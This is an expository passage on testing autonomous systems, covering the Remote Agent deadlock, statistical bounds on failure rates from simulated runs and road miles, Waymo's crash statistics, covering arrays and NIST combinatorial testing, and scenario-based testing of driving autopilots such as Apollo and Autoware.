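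The faulty order had not occurred once in thousands of such races on the ground, according to Nayak and colleagues, or in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed, according to Havelund and colleagues. In 1997, the same NASA group had used a model checker on another part of the executive and found an error of exactly the same form. A thread checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, so it missed an event that arrived between the check and the sleep. The researchers suggested fixing this with a critical section, but their model did not include the code that failed in flight.

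Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives when it stopped. The team spent about ten hours overnight designing and testing a new six-hour scenario to meet the rest. They also wrote a patch for the deadlock, but the managers of Deep Space One decided not to send it, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May with the fault still in place and a contingency procedure ready.

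This time the executive kept running. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes how the program restarted an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, then traced a misleading reading to a bad sensor rather than the device it was measuring. Both failures were simulated, as was a later stuck thruster. The one unplanned problem occurred when supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's startup, and its model of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

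The decision about the patch shows another drawback of a long list of tests. In principle, a repaired program has to be tested again from the start. As the flight approached, a review board rejected more and more of the proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often judged that a known fault in a well-tested program was safer than a repair that nobody had time to test.

### Three separate barriers

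Remote Agent ran into three different problems, and only one of them was combinatorial explosion. The number of inputs had little to do with the deadlock, since the team could have run the same scenario repeatedly on the ground and seen it pass every time.

One limit is having too many cases to run, such as the 30 billion combinations of planner inputs. Every case is known, and an engineer with enough time could run them all. Faster simulators help a little, but a good reason to leave cases out helps much more.

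The deadlock is an example of a different problem, in which the same input can produce different behaviour. The fuel controller was deterministic, so one run per sequence was enough. When the scheduler's timing affects the outcome, one run shows only that one order of steps worked. If engineers can control the scheduler, they can test each order as a separate case, and the difficulty is then the number of cases. They can't do this on an ordinary test machine, where thousands of repetitions may keep producing the same common orders. Smith and colleagues did control one source of variation this way. The planner used pseudo-random numbers for some choices, so they treated the seed, which determines the whole random series, as a parameter and tested three values.

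The last problem is cases that nobody thought to list. The planner's testers assumed that turning the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes. In trials outside the formal test programme, the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in the time allowed, partly because real turns could take more than an hour. The team discovered this before the flight and designed the flight scenario to avoid it. Running all 30 billion combinations would not have revealed the problem, because none of them included a turn longer than 20 minutes.

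In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) centre their argument about future autonomous systems on cases of this kind. They write that such systems will work in conditions that nobody can predict during development. Developers have limited control over the surroundings, new kinds of objects and events keep appearing, and the number of combinations explodes. They ask how engineers can assure anyone that a system will behave safely "before many complex conditions are even conceived".

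One of their examples is a robot that parks cars. A customer might reasonably ask whether it would notice a child on the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do if someone ran after it shouting. Once someone mentions these cases, an engineer can add them to a list, so strictly speaking they are no longer examples of the problem. But they suggest how easily a parking test made up of car sizes, bay widths and approach angles could leave out something important.

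The harm may also be missing from the list. Harel and colleagues imagine a small delivery vehicle in a factory yard that reaches its destination without hitting anyone but splashes people as it drives through a puddle, or startles them by arriving silently. The simulator might well include the puddle, but the run will still pass if the oracle checks only for collisions.

*Autonomics* is a position paper that supports its view with examples rather than experiments. It doesn't establish how often unlisted cases cause failures, or whether a robot in a narrow setting meets enough of them to matter. The turns that took over an hour are better evidence that such gaps occur in practice, but they come from a single project.

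Testers of ordinary software can at least check that they have run every line of code or every branch. Sifakis argues in his 2026 text that no comparable measure of coverage exists for neural networks, whose internal structure nobody can meaningfully analyse, or for the situations a self-driving car will meet. Without one, he writes, nobody can say when a vehicle has passed enough tests to be safe, even after a very large number of simulated miles.

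## What millions of random runs or miles can show

A team that can't run all 95 trillion versions of the street crossing can run a random sample of them. Even if the sample is a tiny fraction of the cases, the team can use it to estimate an upper limit on how often the robot fails.

### Three million crossings without a failure

Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of crossings. Each random run then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs so many runs that a robot failing at rate p would have a chance of only 1 − C of passing them all:

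e^(−pn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C)/p

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so n is about 3/p. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million crossings therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, the 10,000 simulators that needed 3,000 years for the full list would finish these runs in about 50 minutes.

The 95 per cent means that a robot failing once in a million crossings or more often would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that this particular robot has a 95 per cent chance of failing less often than that, because that chance also depends on what the engineer knew beforehand.

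A campaign with failures can still support the same limit if it includes more runs, 4.7 million in total for one failure and 6.3 million for two.

### Why the number of parameters drops out

The formula relates the number of runs, the failure rate and the confidence. It doesn't include the number of parameters, because each run draws a value for every parameter at once and the oracle reduces the result to a pass or a fail. Statistically, each run is like a toss of a heavily biased coin, however many parameters affect the bias. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

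Adding a pedestrian makes the full list 625 times as long, but the random sample still needs 3 million runs, although each may be a little slower. Random draws can also fall anywhere in a parameter's range, so the engineer no longer has to pick five values.

But this conclusion is weaker than one from an exhaustive test. Three million runs cover only about one in 32 million of the crossings on the list. If all the crossings are equally likely, a robot that fails once in a million still fails in 95 million of them. The sample bounds the overall failure rate but doesn't show which crossings the robot fails, so the failures could all involve children, for instance.

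### What the sample takes for granted

Rare failures are hard to measure by sampling because the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of one in a million, a fleet that makes 100,000 crossings a day would have a failure every ten days on average. To show that the fleet fails less than once in ten years, the team would need about 1.1 billion runs, which would take 13 days on the 10,000 simulators and is still feasible. Whole working shifts are harder to test, since simulating 3 million eight-hour shifts in real time would take the same machines 100 days and would only show that failures occur in at most one in a million shifts.

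When failures are common, a small sample is enough to estimate their rate. *TeraSim* (2025) reports a test of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 random episodes of simulated traffic. The module crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, whose rate the paper gives as 1.86 crashes per million miles. Showing that a system crashes no more often than a human would take about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash. Engineers can reduce this mileage by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for the difference afterwards.

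The sample also has to resemble the crossings the robot will make. Suppose the robot fails once in 100,000 crossings in heavy rain and never in other weather. If an engineer assumes heavy rain in 1 per cent of crossings, the robot will fail once in 10 million simulated crossings on average and has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3 million runs. In a city with heavy rain in 20 per cent of crossings, the same robot fails twice in a million. The engineer's calculation is correct for the assumed weather, but more runs with that weather would not correct the estimate for the city.

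Runs must be independent too. Three million small variations on 300 recorded streets give the engineer much less information than 3 million separately drawn streets. A simulator in which low sun never dazzles the camera will not produce failures caused by low sun, however long it runs. Since simulated runs are easy to add, the assumed distribution and the simulator will often be weaker points than the number of runs.

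### RAND's 275 million miles

Driving on real roads exposes a car to real traffic and weather without a simulator, but miles are slow to collect. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to compare the safety of self-driving cars with that of human drivers. They used American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

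The failure-free bound gives 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million. Because a real fleet will have some failures, they also asked two harder questions.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
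|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the number of deaths needed for a reasonably precise estimate. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)^2 = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would need more miles, because its deaths would be rarer.

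The figure of 11 billion miles assumes an improvement of 20 per cent, so it does not apply to every self-driving car. If the true improvement were 5 per cent, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If self-driving cars reduced deaths by 80 per cent, there would be an 87 per cent chance of two deaths or fewer in about 580 million miles, which would be enough to show a rate below the human one.

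Kalra and Paddock simplified their task by treating the human rates of deaths, injuries and crashes as known and fixed. In fact, the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and people don't report all injuries and crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

### One failure in a billion

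Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier, with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take about 114 years.

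Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. That was reasonable for expensive fault-tolerant computers, but copies of simulated software are cheap. If 10,000 simulators each ran a hundred times as fast as real time, they would reach the expected first failure in just over a year. But to support a claim of one failure in a billion missions, both the simulator and the distribution of inputs would have to be extremely accurate.

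They also checked whether testers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six repairs. A curve fitted to these figures predicted that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each fault took longer to appear than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

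Fast testing helps if a system rarely receives inputs. A system that handles one input a day, and can be tested on one every tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Flight controllers, however, handle at least ten inputs a second, and testers can't change that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, arrived at a similar limit by asking what a failure-free record says about the future. If an engineer starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, every rate is equally plausible), then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

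t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be 10^−9, the system must already have run for about 10^10 hours without failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

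A program could still be that reliable, or even free of faults, without any feasible test being able to show it.

### Many kinds of rare event

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a reason why testing and repairing a vehicle may stop making it safer. Rare events on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a great many kinds of event, each extremely rare.

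In a hypothetical example, two delivery robots each fail once in a million crossings. Robot A has ten weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million crossings. Robot B has 10,000 weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in 10 billion crossings. In 100 million test crossings, each robot fails about 100 times.

Robot A's testers see each of its ten weaknesses about ten times. If they repair all ten, the failures stop. Robot B's testers see about 100 different weaknesses, almost all of them once. If they repair every one, 9,900 remain and the failure rate falls by 1 per cent. After another 100 million crossings and 100 more repairs, it falls by about 1 per cent again.

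The failure-free bound still holds for both robots as long as nobody changes them. The heavy tail matters to a team that expects to improve safety by fixing everything it finds. It also makes the simulator likely to leave something out, since each kind of event in the tail is too rare for the simulator's builders to have come across.

Only measurement can establish how heavy the tail is for driving. The program in Butler and Finelli's example behaved more like robot A at first, because its first three repairs removed almost all failures. But driving does produce odd combinations. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise, and the car dragged her. Cruise ended its driverless service the same month.

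### Using what engineers already know

One reply to these large numbers is that engineers usually start with some view of the failure rate. They may have proved parts of the program correct or have years of experience with a similar design. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them count such evidence while assuming the worst about everything else. Strigini and others at City, University of London, have applied this method to self-driving cars.

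Suppose evidence of this kind makes an engineer 90 per cent sure that the robot fails at most once in 10 million crossings. The engineer has no evidence about the remaining 10 per cent. For the purpose of showing a rate below one in a million, the worst case is a robot that fails just slightly more often than that, because testing has the most trouble exposing it. The odds that the robot is good enough start at 9 to 1. After n runs without a failure, they are at least

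9 × e^(0.0000009 × n)

where 0.0000009 is the difference between the two failure rates. The odds reach 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95 per cent, after about 830,000 runs instead of 3 million.

The number of runs saved depends on how confident the engineer is at the start. An engineer who starts 50 per cent sure needs about 3.3 million runs, slightly more than the simple formula requires, while one who starts 96 per cent sure needs none. The method is therefore reliable only if the starting belief of 90 per cent is well justified, and a team that wants to avoid testing has a motive to be optimistic about it.

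Another reply is to count something more frequent than deaths. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is true of deaths but overstates the mileage needed for injuries, for which her own report gives 3.9 million failure-free miles as enough. A later study found that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than would be expected of human drivers.

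A drop in injuries need not mean an equally large drop in deaths. If the same mistakes cause bruises at low speed and deaths at high speed, injuries are a good guide to deaths. But a car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people, with few minor crashes beforehand to reveal it.

### Waymo's record on the road

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. The company was driving more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet. At that pace, it would reach 500 million miles, the lower end of Agnew's target, about a year later, though he meant miles without an accident.

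Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

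Waymo had about 180 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts more than 1,000, which is 82 per cent fewer, and these counts are large enough to make the statistics solid. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it and therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

For serious injuries, the percentages imply about 3 crashes compared with 58. Waymo takes these from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't received the report by publication, so the count of 3 could rise.

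Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would have slightly too few miles to show, using the failure-free bound at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower.

Employees of Waymo did most of this research, though some of it has passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues published a comparison of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The insurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo of insurance claims over about 25 million miles. They found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury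 than among drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than among drivers of recent vehicle models.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

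This study has not yet passed peer review, and its mileage data come from Waymo. The researchers call their judgements subjective. The results also differed between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

### How much the benchmark matters

For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo starts from county data, gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. The IIHS study uses police reports for the wider urban area and doesn't add such an estimate. The two benchmarks also cover different periods.

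Waymo has good reasons to adjust the human benchmark, since busy streets have more crashes and people leave many unreported, but the exact percentage then depends on the adjustments. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was about 76 per cent below the human rate, rather than the 90 per cent Waymo reports. For all areas together, Waymo reports a rate 82 per cent below the human one, assuming that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from police data. Without that adjustment, the figure would be about 74 per cent. These differences are considerable, but Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate with or without the adjustments.

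Empty robotaxis also complicate injury comparisons, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that the IIHS study counted were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from all companies with those of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. The share was 44 per cent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

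Jang's figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's lower crash rates.

These results apply to particular streets in particular cities. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where the company had driven few miles, and covers cities with little snow. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to new locations or to other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to check them.

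### After a software update

The failure-free bound assumes that p stays constant. A software update can change p, so strictly, the miles before the update are evidence about a different system. Most of the program is usually unchanged, so the old miles are probably still some evidence about the new version, but the formula provides no way to calculate how much.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far. The pooled result is weaker evidence about whether the version now on the road is safe, and Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to approve each release.

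Suppose a release lasts four weeks and covers 16 million miles. At the rates in Waymo's human benchmark, people would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, enough to make a comparison with a single release quite informative. They would have three or four serious-injury crashes, so a release with none would only just show that it was better than people at avoiding them. They would cause about 0.2 deaths, which is too few to learn anything from.

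Pooling data across releases can hide a bad one. If the latest release had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have about 21 instead of 11, but Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, too little to cause alarm. The 21 crashes would stand out in figures for the release's four weeks alone, but by then it would already have been on the road for a month.

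Simulation has a clear advantage here because the robot's team can run 3 million new crossings in another 50 minutes after every update. The crossings have to be new. If the team repairs the robot until it passes all 3 million old ones, it has fitted the robot to those cases, and the result no longer puts an upper bound on the failure rate for other crossings. Many teams can't run a complete new sample after every small change, so they choose a limited set of tests to repeat.

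## Choosing a small set of cases that covers the combinations

A team limited to a few dozen runs can choose them so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. If the delivery robot fails whenever heavy rain coincides with a child on the road, one of those runs will show the failure. Mathematicians call such a test set a covering array.

### Nine runs instead of 81

Four parameters of the street crossing with three values each have 3^4 = 81 combinations. These nine runs cover every pair of values:

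| Run | Rain | Light | Pedestrian | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Day | Adult | Empty |
| 2 | None | Dusk | Child | Half |
| 3 | None | Night | Wheelchair user | Full |
| 4 | Light | Day | Child | Full |
| 5 | Light | Dusk | Wheelchair user | Empty |
| 6 | Light | Night | Adult | Half |
| 7 | Heavy | Day | Wheelchair user | Half |
| 8 | Heavy | Dusk | Adult | Full |
| 9 | Heavy | Night | Child | Empty |

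Any two values from different columns of the table appear together in exactly one run. Heavy rain and a child appear together in run 9, for example, and dusk and a full load in run 8. There are six pairs of columns with nine combinations each, which makes 54 combinations. Each run covers six of them, so nine runs are the fewest that could cover all 54.

The nine runs in the table include only 36 of the 108 combinations of three values. No run has an adult crossing at night in heavy rain, so the runs would miss a fault that needs all three conditions. An array has strength t if it includes every combination of values of any t parameters. The table has strength 2. An array of strength 3 would include the missing combination, and for these four parameters it takes 27 runs.

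### How many runs it takes

Any t parameters with v values each have v^t combinations, and a single run can include only one of them. A covering array therefore needs at least v^t runs. For the robot's 20 five-valued parameters, the minimum is 25 runs to cover all pairs and 125 to cover all triples, compared with 95 trillion runs to cover every full combination.

Real arrays are often larger than this minimum. Twenty-five runs can cover all pairs for up to six five-valued parameters, but not for 20. An engineer can cover 20 parameters in 45 runs:

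1. Start with a 25-run array for five parameters in which five of the runs are uniform, meaning that all five parameters have the same value.
2. Write the 20 parameters in a grid with four rows and five columns. For the first 25 runs, give each parameter the value that the array has for its column. Parameters in different columns then go through all 25 pairs of values, but parameters in the same column always have equal values.
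3. Add the 20 runs of the array that are not uniform, this time giving each parameter the value for its row. Parameters in the same column are in different rows, so these runs supply the unequal pairs they still lacked.

Raaphorst, Moura and Stevens (2014) published a construction that covers all triples for up to 31 five-valued parameters in 249 runs, about twice the minimum.

Even random choice does fairly well. Suppose an engineer picks N runs at random, with all values equally likely. If C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k parameters, the expected number of combinations that no run includes is

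C(k, t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N

Once this falls below 1, at least one set of N runs must include every combination. Solving for N gives approximately

N = v^t × ln(C(k, t) × v^t)

For the robot, this comes to 208 runs for pairs and 1,478 for triples. The number of parameters appears only inside the logarithm, so extra parameters add few runs. Going from 20 parameters to 40 raises the number of runs for pairs from 208 to 242, while the full list becomes 95 trillion times as long.

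The required strength affects the number of runs far more. Covering all combinations of six parameters takes at least 5^6 = 15,625 runs, and the random formula gives about 316,000. The 10,000 simulators from the earlier examples could finish all 316,000 in just over five minutes.

If each value were equally likely, 3 million random crossings would almost certainly include every combination of six values. But to estimate a failure rate, a team has to sample conditions as often as they occur in the city. Three unrelated conditions that each occur in 1 per cent of crossings then coincide about once in a million crossings, and four about once in 100 million. A covering array includes such combinations however rare they are, so passing it doesn't show how often the robot will fail in service.

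Covering arrays save the most when each run takes a lot of time or resources, for example because it uses real hardware or because people have to study the result, as the Remote Agent team did with its 289 planner cases.

### Where the number six comes from

*Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that "all, or nearly all, failures involve no more than six factors". It recommends testing all combinations of five to seven factors for high assurance.

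Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each reported failure. They used 109 medical device recalls, bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, and 329 error reports from a distributed database at NASA. The table shows the share of failures that required at most a given number of conditions.

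| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing every pair of conditions could have exposed nearly all the failures in the medical devices, but only 70 per cent of those in the server. No failure in the four samples needed more than six conditions to trigger it.

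These samples contain only failures that somebody noticed and could describe. A failure that needs eight independent conditions, each present a fifth of the time, occurs once in about 390,000 uses. People testing a program may never see it, or may see it once and be unable to tell what caused it. A fleet of robots making 100,000 crossings a day would encounter it about every four days. The studies are good evidence that most faults people find in conventional software are simple, but weaker evidence about the faults that remain.

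An array can also reveal a fault only if the chosen values can trigger it. The braking software with a gap in its table between 53 and 54 km/h would pass any array that tested only speeds of 50 and 60 km/h, regardless of the array's strength.

### Cameras and long shifts

None of the four samples involved a neural network that interprets camera images. NIST nevertheless applies the rule to self-driving cars, citing a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance mode, drove into the side of a truck. NIST describes the conditions as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

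An array of strength 4 would have included the combination if those four parameters had been on the list, but somebody would have had to think of the truck's colour and the brightness of the sky beforehand. People describe the failure in terms of four factors, but the network's input is an image with perhaps a million pixels, and a mistake need not depend on any small group of them.

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), whose results NIST quotes, provide some direct evidence for driving systems. They compared covering arrays with random testing and with software that searches for failures. Arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault the researchers had listed, while the other two methods did not do so in every experiment. This is encouraging, but a comparison based on known fault types can't show how many unknown types occur only when four or more factors combine.

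The same problem is clearer in long sequences of events. The robot's eight-hour shift has 480 minutes with four options each, so an engineer could treat each minute as a four-valued parameter. By the random formula, 224 simulated shifts out of the 4^480 possible ones would then be enough to include every pair of events at every pair of times.

Suppose the robot goes into a power-saving mode after 30 quiet minutes and then wakes too slowly to avoid a pedestrian. Most programmers would call this a simple bug, but triggering it depends on 31 factors on the engineer's list, one for each quiet minute and one for the pedestrian. In the 224 shifts, something happens in three minutes out of four, so the robot will almost never get 30 quiet minutes in a row.

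If the engineer adds "minutes since the last event" as a parameter, two factors are enough to trigger the same bug, and a small array will expose it. The rule of six therefore depends on whether the parameters match the causes of failure. Engineers usually have a good idea of which parameters matter for a web server, because its manual lists the settings and inputs, but they have less idea for a learned system or a robot's whole working day.

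### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Many teams already have thousands of tests or recorded drives and want to know what those leave out. NIST's CCM tool calculates the share of t-way combinations that an existing set of tests includes and lists the missing ones.

Suppose the robot's team has done only the six runs in the table that take place by day or at dusk. These runs cover 36 of the 54 pairs, or 67 per cent. Nine of the 18 missing pairs involve night. The team could test the other nine, such as heavy rain with a child, in daytime runs, but might not have noticed they were missing without a count.

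NIST developed these measurements because the usual ones depend on the program's internal structure. In aviation, the standard measure for the most critical software requires tests to show that each condition in the code can affect a decision on its own. According to NIST, meeting this requirement typically takes 85 to 90 per cent or more of the software budget. Like other measures of code coverage, it makes little sense for a neural network. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a test activates, but NIST doubts that this has much to do with safety.

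Measuring inputs avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what is inside the system under test. NIST (2022) describes the aim as showing that the test environment adequately covers the conditions a system may meet in the real world. The tool can't show this by itself, because it counts combinations of parameters that somebody chose.

### From a sentence to a scenario

A covering array needs a list of parameters, and a whole city doesn't provide an obvious one. Engineers in the car industry therefore usually start with types of situation and choose parameters for each. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving that ended in 2019, used three levels of detail for this:

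| Level | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | The situation in words | A car from the next lane cuts in front of the test vehicle |
| Logical scenario | Parameters and their ranges | Test vehicle at 80 to 130 km/h; gap of 5 to 60 metres; other car up to 40 km/h slower |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | 110 km/h; gap of 18 metres; other car 25 km/h slower |

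The numbers are illustrative. A safety expert can discuss the functional scenario without knowing anything about simulators. The logical scenario is a space of cases that engineers can cover with an array, sample at random or search for failures.

The ranges often come from traffic recordings. For a data set called highD, researchers in Aachen flew drones over German motorways and recorded about 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. An engineer can pick out every cut-in in such recordings, measure the gap and the difference in speed, and see how often each value occurs and which values tend to occur together. If drivers usually leave larger gaps at higher speeds, a simulator that draws the two values independently will produce cut-ins that hardly anyone makes.

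The data are thinnest for the dangerous cases. A kind of lane change that occurs once in 1,900 has about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from the 5,600 in the data, and rarer kinds are more likely to be missing. Because drones fly in good weather, the ranges describe driving on dry roads.

Some values within the ranges make a collision unavoidable. On the wet road from the earlier examples, where a car slows by 4 metres per second every second, a vehicle that takes half a second to react needs a gap of about 9.5 metres to avoid a car that is 25 km/h slower. The concrete scenario above leaves plenty of room, but with a gap of 5 metres even a perfect driver would collide. Such impossible cases are common in research. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the other vehicles started at random positions and kept a constant speed. The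 simulator produced 1,109 accidents, and the other vehicles were at fault in all of them.

A catalogue of scenarios gives engineers something to measure coverage against, but a long catalogue can contain little variety. Li and colleagues report that a test generator called DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of those accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes that should not have mattered, such as an extra vehicle out of the car's way. Maps can also lack variety. The simulator Carla comes with ten maps with two roundabouts in total, so a car on random routes will rarely meet one.

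Testing every scenario in a good catalogue still doesn't cover what happens when scenarios combine or follow one another. A car may handle cut-ins and slip roads separately but fail when a vehicle cuts in on a slip road, or it may leave one situation at a speed that makes the next unmanageable.

### Three vehicles at a junction

Li, Sifakis and their colleagues in Beijing and Grenoble have tried to divide driving into few enough types of situation that each can be tested thoroughly. They start from the argument in Li and Wang (2023), *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, that large numbers of simulated miles prove little because some miles test a car much harder than others.

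A careless autopilot can pass thousands of random encounters by luck, because most of them would not end in a collision even if neither driver looked. In a simple merge, for example, two cars approach the same point at equal speeds and can collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at once. If one car starts more than 10 metres further from the point than the other, they will miss each other.

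In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) reduce driving to following a road, merging and crossing. They argue that a car needs to consider only what it can see, and that traffic rules limit its responsibility to a few other vehicles. A test therefore has three vehicles: the car under test, one arriving from a road with priority, and one ahead, beyond the junction.

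The hard decision is when to stop waiting and go. The researchers calculate where it becomes safe from how fast the car can brake and accelerate. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, provides an example:

1. The car is 20 metres from the merging point, at 10 metres per second. If it accelerates, it reaches the point 1.8 seconds later at 12.1 metres per second.
2. In that time, an arriving car at the speed limit of 80 km/h covers 40 metres. It then needs about 60 metres to brake, so it must start at least 100 metres from the merging point.
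3. Apollo must also be able to stop behind a stationary car beyond the merging point. From 12.1 metres per second this takes roughly 23 metres, so the car in front must be at least that far away.

These two distances, 100 and 23 metres, form a critical configuration. Apollo should wait if the other cars are any closer, and merging should be easier if both are further away. The researchers varied the distances from 0 to 320 metres, first in steps of 40 metres and then in smaller steps where the autopilot switched from waiting to going. Because they knew that a safe manoeuvre existed, they could blame a failure on the autopilot.

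They tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots that come with two simulators, Carla and LGSVL.

| Situation | Tests | Tests with a defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging from a side road | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

About 1,400 of the 3,962 defects were collisions. Most of the others were broken rules, such as stopping in the middle of a junction, but Apollo's software also failed outright in 667 lane-change tests. Autoware had no lane-change defects because it never changed lanes, so an oracle that checked only for safety would have passed it on every lane-change test.

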